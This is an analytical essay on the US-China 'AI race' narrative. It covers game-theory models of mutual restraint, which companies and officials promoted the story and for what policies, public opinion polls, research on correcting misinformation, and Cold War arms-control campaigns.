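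A longer version of the model lets the countries choose in rounds, with some chance of AGI arriving in each. Until it does, they earn ordinary returns from AI. If each country picks one pace and sticks to it, mutual restraint is stable as long as

((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*,

where *p* is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, *C* is each country's ordinary return when both keep to the baseline, and *F* is the return to a country that accelerates alone. Take the prisoner's dilemma in the first column of the table, where the second bracket equals 1. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, *C* has to be larger than *F* by only about 0.11. If the chance is 50%, *C* has to be larger by 1. Officials who exaggerate how close AGI is can therefore talk themselves out of restraint even if they judge their rival correctly.

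### Mistrust

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model what happens when two companies each suspect that the other will never stop improving a technology. The technology earns both companies money but could cause a disaster that ends all their earnings. Each company can stop at any time but can't restart. Fudenberg and Koh note that the model may also apply to states such as the United States and China.

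At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he said "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better, but thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

The model's result is fairly reassuring if each company sees at once when the other stops, and both know that both are rational. They go further than a monopolist might, but they stop as long as the danger eventually outweighs the gain from improving the technology. Once it does, a company left racing alone would choose to stop, so its rival can safely stop first.

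This changes if each company thinks the other may be a type that never stops, and if news of a stop takes a while to get through. A company that stops first may then have given up its position for nothing. With the values used in the paper's illustrations and an average delay of two periods, the formulas give two thresholds for how likely each company thinks it is that its rival is rational. Below about 9%, neither ever stops, and disaster is certain. Between about 9% and 17%, they may both stop at once or both race for ever, depending on what each expects. Above 17%, stopping becomes much more likely. At 50%, the chance that two rational companies race for ever is at most about 4%.

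In the first range, two companies that would both gladly stop can destroy themselves because neither believes the other would. This result is harsher than RAND's, where restraint is always a possible outcome of the coordination game. But the mistrust must be extreme, with a company more than 90% sure that its rival is incapable of stopping.

This is partly because the technology in the illustration is so dangerous that stopping is very attractive. If the disaster rate is 40% lower and everything else stays the same, the companies race to disaster whenever they think their rival is less than about 38% likely to be rational. So mistrust can do the most damage when a technology is dangerous enough to be worth stopping but not so dangerous that stopping is obviously right, which is probably how many officials see AI.

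Better monitoring doesn't always help. A company that can quickly find out whether its rival has stopped is tempted to keep going until it has confirmation. In the paper's example, where the chance that a rival is rational is about 8%, the companies can agree to stop at the same moment if news takes more than about 2.3 periods to arrive. If it takes between roughly 0.6 and 2.3 periods, waiting is too tempting and they race to disaster. Stopping first is worthwhile only if news takes less than about 0.6 periods. A half-built inspection system could in principle be worse than none, although this happens only within a narrow range of trust.

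### What an exaggerated belief can do

Critics of the race narrative often focus on showing that China isn't racing. Judging by the models, this is useful in some situations and nearly useless in others. It matters most in a coordination game, where both governments already think the harm from an unsafe race would outweigh the benefit of winning, and each is watching the other. In that situation, overestimating the rival's determination can start a race that neither government wanted, and an accurate estimate can prevent it.

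In a prisoner's dilemma, correcting a government's belief that its rival is racing changes nothing, because a government that thinks the prize is worth the risk will accelerate even if its rival isn't racing. Critics would have to persuade it that the risk is larger or the prize smaller than it thinks. Trump, who thinks people exaggerate AI's dangers, seems closer to this case, so a better estimate of Chinese intentions might not change his mind.

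Exaggerating a rival's capability can do harm whether or not anyone responds, because it makes a leader careless. The German bomb is the clearest historical example, because the United States hurried to beat a competitor that had given up three years before the first test. If the Germans had kept going, the same hurry would have looked like foresight, and the scientists at Los Alamos could not easily have known which situation they were in.

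## How the narrative spreads and what it does to opinion

Few people who believe in an AI race have read a Chinese policy document. They heard about the race from an executive, an official, an advertisement or a news story, and often the person telling them wanted a law, a contract or a vote. These motives help explain why the story has spread so widely, though they don't make it false.

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces who has told the story and why. Liu's article for Transformer draws largely on it. The paper follows the China argument from 2017 into the second Trump administration, through newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings, and records which policies companies linked to it. This evidence shows what people said and what they stood to gain, but it can't show how many listeners they persuaded.

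Liu thinks Silicon Valley has overstated the race, but accepts that some advocates sincerely believe in it. Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, is the main funder of Transformer, which published Liu's article, and also supports the centre where Liu works as a journalist. It also funded CSET and RAND, which Transformer lists among the groups that seem to have shaped the Biden administration's chip controls. So one funder has supported both a prominent critic of the race narrative and some of the institutions that helped turn it into policy. The foundation also has close links with Anthropic. The article discloses all these ties.

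### One story, many requests

Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer about an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." The table gives some of Transformer's examples.

| Who | The argument about China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman of OpenAI, 2017 | China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions of dollars in government funding |
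| Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, 2018 | Limits on technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind | Lighter regulation |
| Alexandr Wang of Scale AI | China was spending three times as much on AI | More military use of AI |
| Anthropic | China could overtake America if it built powerful AI first | Tighter export controls on chips |
| Nvidia | America wins by sharing its technology with the world | Looser export controls on chips |
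| American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, 2025 | State laws would give China a chance to surge ahead | No patchwork of state AI laws |

Altman made his claim to American intelligence officials, according to a *New Yorker* report. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch." Zuckerberg was testifying to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data. Two years earlier he had jogged around Tiananmen Square while trying to win over the Chinese government.

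Defence contractors had the most direct interest. Wang and Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, told Washington that it had to beat China in military AI. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In the same period Palantir won defence contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million. The companies profited, but the Pentagon may not have needed much persuading. Mark Esper, then secretary of defence, was already citing China's ambitions in 2019 when he asked technology companies to work with the military.

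People who accept the race narrative can still disagree about policy. Both sides of the argument over chip exports say they want America to win. Anthropic supports export controls because it takes winning to mean building the most powerful AI first, which makes selling chips to a rival foolish. Nvidia, which sells the chips, called the controls "misguided", and a trade group that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has opposed strengthening them. David Sacks, who takes winning to mean that the world uses American technology, sided with Nvidia. He argued that Chinese AI running on American chips is better than a China that makes its own.

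The arms race idea is useful to many people because it can support opposite policies. Chipmakers, AI labs and defence contractors disagree about exports, but all of them can repeat that America must win. AI Now Institute, a research group that criticises the industry, calls the idea a critical asset for American AI firms because it brings them patronage from their own government, and potentially from other governments that want to compete.

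### Whether companies or officials lead

Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, says "US-associated actors" constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing America to superintelligence. That phrase covers both companies and officials. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks), a review of academic and policy literature, emphasizes the state more. It identifies the main source of the "cold war" framing as state actors and policy pundits who see AI as vital to national security and ideological competition.

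*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, which offer some evidence of how the narrative spreads. Industry witnesses first linked lightly regulated AI to American values, and a number of senators then did the same. Rijul Gupta, the head of DeepMedia AI, agreed that "something needs to be done" but cautioned senators against adopting rules like China's.

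Zuckerberg warned that regulation would leave America behind Chinese companies with different rules, while Gupta warned that the wrong regulation would make America more like China. A senator who heard both could conclude that China regulates AI both too little and too much. The two arguments are compatible if China is permissive about some uses and strict about others, but few speakers at a hearing have time to explain that.

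By May 2025 both parties were using the language of a race. Abiri notes that at a Senate hearing where Altman testified, the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China".

Officials have also talked this way in private, which suggests it is more than a slogan for voters. Amadori and colleagues quote Axios reporters who said that every background conversation with President Biden's senior staff came back to China. The staff were "unusually blunt in private", and worries about ethics, misinformation and jobs came second.

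It is hard to separate companies from the state because people move between them. Under Biden, some of the officials behind the chip controls had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. Under Trump, Michael Kratsios came to the White House from Scale AI and Sriram Krishnan from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, while David Sacks had invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. An official who has spent years in an industry may share its view of China without being lobbied.

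### Four cases from message to outcome

California's SB 1047 would have made AI companies test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their assembly members and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI." The legislature passed the bill anyway. Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed it, but there is little sign that the China argument led to the veto. He mainly objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were.

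OpenAI used the argument more broadly in its 2025 comments on the forthcoming AI Action Plan. According to Transformer, the document mentions China more than 30 times and brings it into every policy proposal, including faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules for training data. The finished plan called for more data centres and more government use but proposed nothing on copyright, where authors and publishers opposed OpenAI. The administration already wanted to build and buy more AI, so the plan is better evidence that OpenAI understood what the administration wanted than that it changed anyone's mind.

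Other money has gone into reaching voters. Fortune (2025) reported the launch of Leading the Future, a $100 million network of super PACs (groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections). Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". In May 2026 *WIRED* reported that the network's non-profit arm, Build American AI, was behind a campaign that paid influencers to post about Chinese AI. Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a hostile press release about the investigation, says that the campaign used outside vendors to court "left-of-center" influencers, and that the advertisements on TikTok and Instagram carried no disclosure. The press release also calls OpenAI a funder of the network, though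 Fortune named Brockman rather than the company.

The choice of influencers makes sense, because Democrats care much less than Republicans about leading the world in AI. We don't know whether the posts changed any minds. Hiding the sponsor could make a message more persuasive, because viewers who think a post is someone's own opinion have no reason to discount it. But hiding the sponsor also gives opponents a scandal to publicise.

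The fourth case is an executive order that President Trump postponed on 21 May 2026, hours before he was due to sign it. Under the order, companies could have voluntarily given security agencies their most advanced models for testing up to 90 days before release. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated they were in favour. Trump told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead: "we're leading China, we're leading everybody".

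People close to the decision gave other explanations:

- A source told Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) that the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation".
- David Sacks reportedly told Trump that voluntary testing would become a licensing system in practice, and that a later administration could easily make it mandatory.
- Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) heard that several chief executives could not make it to the ceremony.
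- Semafor credited lobbying by Sacks, Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, which appealed to officials who wanted faster AI development. Musk publicly disputed that he had pressed for the delay, as PYMNTS reported.

Trump used the race to justify the delay, but he might well have delayed without it. The effect was also limited, since an executive order the following month set up a similar voluntary framework, with access up to 30 days before release instead of 90. If lobbying explains the difference, it gained the companies up to two months per model.

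Trump's reason is odd next to one that Sacks gave in January 2025. After DeepSeek released R1, Sacks said the model showed that the race was very competitive and that Trump had therefore been right to cancel Biden's executive order on AI. Trump had cancelled it on the day R1 came out, so the model is unlikely to have influenced him. Sixteen months later, Trump argued that America was ahead of everyone and must not risk its lead. Someone who accepts both arguments will never find a good time to regulate, because they treat regulation as a handicap when the race is close and as a risk to America's lead when it is well ahead.

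### What Americans think

Americans say they want to lead in AI, especially if a pollster doesn't mention any downsides. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 people. On a scale from 0 to 10, 72% rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or higher, and 37% gave it a 10. The figures for concern about Chinese leadership were almost identical. RAND concluded that the public broadly agreed with the White House.

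A year later enthusiasm looked weaker, although the question was different. In June 2026, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43% of 3,488 adults thought it extremely or very important for America to lead the world in developing AI, 34% thought it somewhat important, and 22% thought it not too important or not important at all. More Republicans (54%) than Democrats (34%) chose one of the top two answers. The gap between age groups was wider, with 56% of people over 64 choosing one of those answers, compared with 26% of those under 30.

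Pew also asked who was ahead. Only 12% said America, 36% said China, 18% said the two were about equal and a third weren't sure. Almost every expert estimate puts America ahead, by months if not years. Years of warnings about China and the publicity around DeepSeek may have contributed to the mistake. But although more people think China is ahead than America, most don't seem desperate to catch up, which suggests that such warnings don't automatically produce support for racing.

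Foreign opinion has moved in a similar direction. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* describes a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the consultancy Public First. In 11 of them, a clear majority thought China had overtaken America in AI capability. That complicates an American strategy of persuading allies to buy from the leader, although respondents trusted China less than they admired its technology.

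When pollsters ask people to choose between AI safety rules and keeping the lead over China, more people usually choose the rules. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports an April 2026 Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters. A majority preferred stricter AI rules even if America might lose its lead. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats, but more of them favored regulation than opposed it. The firm's March 2025 survey found similar support for rules that made American companies less competitive, but it also found majority support for keeping America's lead and slowing China's progress.

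Two other polls from 2026 had similar results, though both sponsors had a stake in the outcome. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations worried about AI and copyright, commissioned a poll that found guardrails were more popular than leading China in technology (Jones, 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, surveyed Republican voters and found that 79% favoured government safety tests before release and 87% favoured letting the government block models that threaten national security.

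The institute published those figures the day after Trump postponed his order. That week more than 60 of his supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had signed a letter asking him to test and approve powerful models before release. Calls from Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg seem to have influenced him more than the letter. The race narrative can therefore affect policy without persuading the public, as long as it gives a president a respectable reason for something he already wants to do.

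Most people want both American leadership and safety rules, and their answers depend on whether the question makes them give something up, so the polls contradict each other less than they seem to. Internet Governance Project (2026) finds the same combination of views among powerful people in AI policy. It calls the safety and race narratives incompatible, because one recommends slowing down together and the other speeding up alone, and finds it "weird" that so many of the big players want to believe both. The voters' position is easier to defend, since moderate testing would not necessarily make America lose its lead.

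In RAND's survey, people more familiar with AI applications cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about Chinese leadership. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, found that people who knew more about AI were also more supportive of regulating it. The study's experiment on what AI rules should aim for did not vary whether people read about an AI race.

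### Whether race language changes minds

Experiments that do vary race messages about AI are scarce. The main one is GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published in 2019 by a research group then at Oxford University. Every participant first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between America and China was beginning. A control group read nothing more, and three other groups each read a short news article:

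- One article quoted a senior National Security Council official and argued that America should invest heavily to stay ahead.
- One quoted Elon Musk and warned that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- One gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then rated two statements: that America should invest more in military AI even if this made the arms race worse, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China even if this meant giving up some advantages.

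The messages had little effect, except for the Musk article, which reduced agreement with the statement on military investment by 27%. The article in favour of staying ahead had no clear effect on either answer.

Even the control group had read about an arms race, so the experiment doesn't show that race talk is harmless. It tested the effect of also telling people that America should win the race, or that it could end in war. A better test would compare people who read about an "arms race" with people who read the same facts described as ordinary competition.

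The result for Musk's warning is also less reliable than it looks. Hawking's article made nearly the same point without the same effect, so the messenger or some detail of wording may have mattered more than the argument. GovAI's *Additional data analysis results* gives a total sample of 2,000, or about 500 people per group. GovAI tested the effect of three articles on responses to two statements, which makes six tests. If none of the articles had any influence, six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would still produce at least one apparent effect about 26% of the time.

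A more reliable finding is that participants didn't see military investment and cooperation as opposites. On average they weakly agreed with both, and the correlation between their answers was only −0.05, meaning that support for one barely predicted opposition to the other. GovAI concluded that a warning about an arms race has to explain that building up military AI could make cooperation harder, since many readers won't notice this themselves.

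Research on metaphors in other fields suggests that word choice can shift opinion, but the evidence is unsettled. Stephen Flusberg and colleagues found that Americans who read about a "war" against climate change felt more urgency than those who read about a "race" against it. Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky found that people favoured tougher policing after reading about crime as a "beast" rather than as a "virus", but some later researchers failed to reproduce the effect. In January 2025, Wang ran a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War." If the climate result carries over to AI, readers would have felt more urgency than if the advertisement had said "race".

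Beliefs about what a rival is doing may matter more than metaphors. A Gallup poll of 3,128 adults in spring 2025, reported in Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), found that 39% supported developing AI-enabled weapons and 48% opposed it. When respondents were asked to suppose that another country was building them, support rose to 53%, and the share who strongly supported American AI weapons roughly doubled, from 12% to 25%. The headline mentions China, but Axios describes the question as being about another country in general, so support might have been even higher if the question had named China.

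That is a large change for one added fact, and it is close to the first step of a self-fulfilling prophecy. But the change was in opinion about weapons. In the Change Research survey, the prospect of losing the lead to China did not turn most voters against regulating AI. The race argument probably persuades the public best on military subjects, and companies that use it against consumer protection or copyright law are overextending it.

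### Safety advocates in America and China

The narrative can also make one side of a debate look disloyal. After Bernie Sanders's event with two Chinese scientists, Doug Kelly, who runs the American Edge Project, said that Chinese propaganda was aimed at convincing Americans to stop building data centres. He claimed that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it." A charge of unknowingly helping a foreign government is much harder for a senator to rebut with evidence than an argument about electricity or jobs. Scott Bessent instead responded by redefining safety, writing that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any country but America set the global standard.

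The participant at the 2025 Shanghai conference who complained about the Action Plan's opening line had a similar problem. Chinese advocates of guardrails have to explain why their country should be careful while the American government says it is seeking dominance, and their opponents can reply that America won't slow down. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told Transformer that the race framing "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement."

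Chinese safety advocates also lose contacts. Amadori and colleagues cite a Reuters report that China has told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States because of security concerns. Beijing may have been more worried about espionage or arrests than about American speeches. But each country's suspicion makes it harder for the other's researchers to explain what their government is doing, so mistaken estimates last longer.

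American race talk has not stopped safety work in China. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* reports that researchers from Tsinghua University and two other leading institutions launched a national AI safety network the same week Washington was pulling back from international efforts in Paris. In March 2026, members of the US-based Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University to compare their countries' rules for advanced AI. The article argues that such research cooperation has grown during the political freeze, though it had not led the two governments to coordinate regulation or enforcement.

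Chinese support for regulation also has domestic sources that American rhetoric may not affect. The Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, reported a 2024 survey of students at two elite Chinese universities. Four in five thought AI would do more good than harm, yet 31% said the government should regulate it and only 6% said it should not. Optimism about AI didn't turn these students against regulation, as it often does elsewhere. Students aren't policymakers, and the survey doesn't show how they would respond to an American bid for dominance. But a Chinese official who wants guardrails can defend them as a way to get AI's benefits, without first convincing anyone that America will slow down too.

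## What works against a narrative, and what backfires

Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on how to change false beliefs. Most tested ordinary people on claims with a known answer, such as whether crime was rising. The race narrative includes some claims like that, for example about what China's published plans contain, and the experiments are a good guide to correcting them. But the narrative's central claim is a judgement that losing would be worse than hurrying, and officials' judgement counts most. The experiments are a poor guide to changing that judgement. The best evidence on how to change it comes from the Cold War and from Washington in 2026.

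### Whether rebuttal backfires

In *When Corrections Fail* (2010), Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler gave 130 American students a mock news story in which President Bush defended the invasion of Iraq. Some also read that an official investigation had found no weapons of mass destruction. Conservatives who read this correction became more likely to think Iraq had had such weapons. This "backfire effect" became famous, but the second round of tests did not reproduce the Iraq result among conservatives as a whole.

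Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for the effect on a much larger scale in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019). They tested corrections with more than 10,100 people on 52 polarised issues, where backfire seemed most likely. They found no correction that triggered it. On average, people moved towards the facts even when the facts were awkward for their side.

People who would rather keep the race narrative quiet worry instead that a rebuttal will introduce it to people who had never heard it. Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and Matthew Chadwick tested this in *Can Corrections Spread Misinformation to New Audiences?* (2020), with 1,718 participants in three experiments. A week after reading a correction of an unfamiliar false claim, people believed the claim no more than a control group that had seen neither the claim nor the correction.

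That weakens the case for silence, but only for claims that are plainly false. A rebuttal of the race narrative often has to grant that a lasting lead in AI is possible, and no participant in these experiments had to reject one part of an idea while accepting another. Stein-Perlman's fear that officials will remember only that AI is powerful is still untested.

### How much a rebuttal achieves

Corrections usually work, but only partly. In *How to Unring the Bell* (2018), Nathan Walter and Sheila Murphy combined 65 studies with a total of 23,604 participants. They measured effects as correlations, where 0 means that a correction did nothing and 1 would be a perfect effect. The average was 0.35, but it was 0.48 for false claims that researchers had invented for the experiment, 0.14 for real-world ones, and 0.15 for political ones.

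Corrections that gave people a coherent alternative explanation worked much better than ordinary fact-checks, scoring 0.55 against 0.25. This suggests that critics would persuade more people by offering another account of what China is doing than by only saying that there is no race. Matt Sheehan, for example, describes a ruling party that wants AI for economic and political purposes.

People who accept a correction can still reason as if the original claim were true. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect, and they disagree about its size. Man-pui Sally Chan and colleagues, in *Debunking* (2017), analysed 52 samples with 6,878 people and found that the false claim still had a large effect after correction, between 0.75 and 1.06 standard deviations. Walter and Riva Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 people and found a much smaller remaining effect, a correlation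 of 0.05.

Their findings about what makes correction difficult matter more here than the averages. Chan and colleagues found that false claims were harder to dislodge when people had thought of their own reasons for believing them. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections were less effective when the claim came from a credible source, when people had heard it many times, and when the correction came late. The idea of an AI race meets all these conditions. Presidents and national commissions have been telling officials about the race for nine years, and many of those officials have written speeches and budgets to justify it.

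Corrections worked better when they came from whoever had spread the claim. Eric Schmidt chaired the commission that told Congress the US had to win the AI race, so he is a more useful critic of an AGI Manhattan Project than most academics.

Repetition also works against critics over time. Nyhan argued in 2021 that misperceptions last because corrections wear off while politicians and the media keep repeating false claims. This can happen even if corrections don't backfire. A single report or open letter is therefore unlikely to make a lasting difference against a phrase the president uses every few weeks.

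### From facts to judgements, and from voters to officials

People may accept a corrected fact without changing the judgement they based on it. *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood, 2020) reports that when Donald Trump's supporters saw corrections of his claims about crime and unemployment during the 2016 presidential campaign, their beliefs became more accurate, but they liked him just as much as before. An official could similarly learn that China's Five-Year Plan gives AGI less than half a sentence and still want to race. The United States continued its missile build-up after intelligence had disproved the missile gap, which suggests that this happens outside experiments too.

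Few experiments have used officials. The most encouraging is *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), in which Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira, Gautam Rao and Juan Francisco Santini worked with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. They told a random group of mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Those mayors' municipalities were 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters. But slowing AI, unlike sending the letters, would be expensive and would give some voters or lobbies a reason to oppose it.

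In a 2012 study of 1,169 American state legislators, Nyhan and Reifler sent some of them letters warning that fact-checkers could damage their reputations. Fact-checkers and reporters later questioned the accuracy of statements by under 3% of the legislators who had received no warning, and by roughly half that share of those who had. The threat of public checking might likewise discourage specific false claims, such as Sam Altman's 2017 story of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", but it would not deter claims that nobody can check, such as "whoever wins AI wins".

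*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a forum post by the head of a think tank that lobbies on AI risk, argues for talking to officials privately and repeatedly. The post estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had one serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. One conversation would probably not be enough. The post cites research on deep canvassing, in which a campaigner listens to a voter at length on the doorstep. In Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's experiments with 6,869 voters, deep canvassing shifted attitudes towards immigrants and transgender people by about 0.08 standard deviations, a small change that lasted at least four months.

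The author concludes that officials need to hear the same message from several independent people, and that funders are wrong to dismiss this as duplication. This fits the research on repetition, but the author admits to having an interest in funding for advocacy. The subject seems to be spreading. By the post's count, 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. But people can discuss AGI without opposing a race to it, as Aschenbrenner often does.

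### Warning people in advance

Prebunking, also called inoculation, means warning people about a misleading argument before they meet it. In *Psychological Inoculation Improves Resilience Against Misinformation on Social Media* (2022), Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues tested five short videos about manipulation techniques. In six controlled experiments with 6,464 people, the videos made viewers better at recognising the techniques. The team also ran videos as YouTube advertisements and asked 22,632 users a test question. People who had seen a video recognised the technique about 5% more often. That gain is small, but advertising makes it cheap to reach millions of viewers.

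One of the five techniques was the false dichotomy, which presents two options as if there were no others. "Either America builds superintelligence first or China rules the world" may be an example, since it leaves out the possibilities that nobody builds it soon or that no lead is decisive. But the two sides disagree about whether it is a false dichotomy, so a video that told viewers to distrust such choices would be taking a side while appearing to teach critical thinking.

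Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham (2023) reanalysed studies of two inoculation games and found that the games had mostly made players more likely to call any headline false, including true ones. If a similar campaign made officials suspicious of every report about Chinese AI, they could miss a real Chinese programme. In five experiments with more than 11,000 people, Rakoen Maertens and colleagues (2025) found that protection from inoculation faded as people forgot what they had learned, and that reminders helped to restore it.

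It is too late to warn anyone in Washington about the race narrative as a whole. A narrower warning could still help, because new scares will come, as they did after DeepSeek's R1. Analysts could publish the signs of a Chinese crash programme in advance, so that officials can check the next alarming headline against them. Such a list wouldn't share the weakness Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found, because it would make true alarms more convincing and false ones less convincing.

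### Blocking and removing

Most of the good evidence on suppression concerns its more severe forms. On 29 September 2014, during the Hong Kong protests, China suddenly blocked Instagram. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts studied the effects in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018), using location-tagged posts and data on app downloads. Roughly half of the active users they followed in mainland China stopped posting. Many of the others installed virtual private networks (VPNs) to get around the block. One VPN app rose from 1,229th to sixth place in China's iPhone download chart almost overnight. With a VPN, people could also reach sites that China had blocked for years, and more of them joined Twitter and Facebook and read banned political pages on Wikipedia.

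So the block reduced Instagram's audience but also introduced many people to material they had never looked for. Hobbs and Roberts attribute this to the block's suddenness. People lost something they used every day for fun, which gave them a reason to learn how to evade censorship when political news alone had not.

Removing individual accounts has had better results. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts that had been spreading misinformation. Stefan McCabe and colleagues (2024) tracked more than 500,000 American users in *Post-January 6th Deplatforming Reduced the Reach of Misinformation on Twitter* and found that misinformation fell among people who had followed the removed accounts. Many similar users left without being banned. McCabe and colleagues couldn't determine how much of the fall the removals caused, because the attack also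 changed what people were posting in the same days. They also couldn't see what the departing users read elsewhere.

Neither case offers much help to opponents of the race narrative. Twitter could act because it controlled the service and the accounts were marginal. The best-known spreaders of the race narrative are the president, the treasury secretary and the heads of large companies, who could reach the public without any particular platform. Trying to silence them would also make the news and let them complain of censorship. The closest practical equivalent to Twitter's removals would be taking down undisclosed paid advertisements about Chinese AI, which would leave unpaid talk untouched.

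### Campaigns against the nuclear arms race

Cold War campaigners faced a problem closer to this one, since they had to change officials' strategic judgement. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms control researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982 about a million people marched in New York, many in support of this "nuclear freeze". That November, voters approved it in eight of the nine states that put it on the ballot. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in May 1983, by 278 votes to 149.

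Ronald Reagan changed his language early. In April 1982 he said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and told people protesting against nuclear war that he was with them. Arms talks opened in June, but the nuclear freeze never happened. American missiles arrived in West Germany in late 1983, and Reagan won 49 states the following year. The treaty that removed those missiles did not come until December 1987.

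Jeffrey Knopf's *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) argues that public pressure helped push the Reagan administration into talks. That is plausible given the dates. But the 1987 treaty has stronger explanations, above all that Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985 and needed to rescue a failing economy. Reagan himself also detested nuclear weapons, and a war scare in November 1983 seems to have shaken him.

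People could support a nuclear freeze while believing that the arms race was real and the Soviet Union was dangerous. When asked "what about the Russians?", they could answer that the freeze would apply to both sides. A joint, verified pause in AI would also apply to both sides. Critics of the arms race narrative who begin by arguing that China isn't racing have a harder case to make than Forsberg did.

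The nuclear winter warnings cast doubt on whether any country could win a nuclear war. In December 1983 Carl Sagan and four colleagues published calculations in *Science* suggesting that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to freeze the interiors of continents. If the calculations were right, a country that destroyed its enemy without being hit itself might still starve. The argument that an AI race could end with nobody in control of the winning system casts similar doubt on whether anyone could win that race.

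Leaders took notice of the research on nuclear winter. In 1985 Reagan mentioned scientists' fear that a nuclear war would have no victor, and in 2000 Gorbachev recalled the research as "a great stimulus" to act. The Pentagon also accepted in 1985 that nuclear winter was possible, but concluded that this strengthened the case for the weapons and missile defences it already wanted. The world's stock of warheads kept growing until 1986, when it reached roughly 70,000. By then other scientists had published milder estimates, which let critics say that Sagan had exaggerated. A frightening forecast can evidently change what leaders say without changing their weapons programmes, since each side can read it as a reason to deter the other more firmly.

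Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) describes a quieter method. It uses Soviet archives, memoirs and interviews to trace how meetings between Soviet and Western scientists affected Moscow's decisions. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, saw nothing wrong with missile defences because, in his view, they only protected people. American scientists argued to their Soviet colleagues, at the Pugwash conferences and elsewhere, that such defences would make the other side build more missiles. Five years later the two countries signed a treaty limiting missile defences. This is a rare case in which a government seems to have changed its mind about a strategic question. But Moscow also had more ordinary motives, since its own missile defence system worked poorly and it feared that the Americans would build a better one.

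In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests, and the following summer he let American scientists from a private environmental group set up earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site. US officials had long said Moscow would never allow such monitoring. The United States kept testing anyway, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987.

Evangelista thinks the scientists' influence depended on how each government worked. Few people made decisions in Moscow, so outsiders struggled to get a hearing, but an adviser who won over the leader could change policy quickly. In Washington, almost anyone could get a hearing, but many people could block a change. If the same holds for AI, contacts between Chinese and American researchers could matter more in Beijing than in Washington. The researchers would still need a leader who wanted to listen. Gorbachev may have used the scientists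 to justify cuts he already wanted for economic reasons.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies could be close to automating AI research, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They didn't dispute that there is a race, and said the tools were needed because every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

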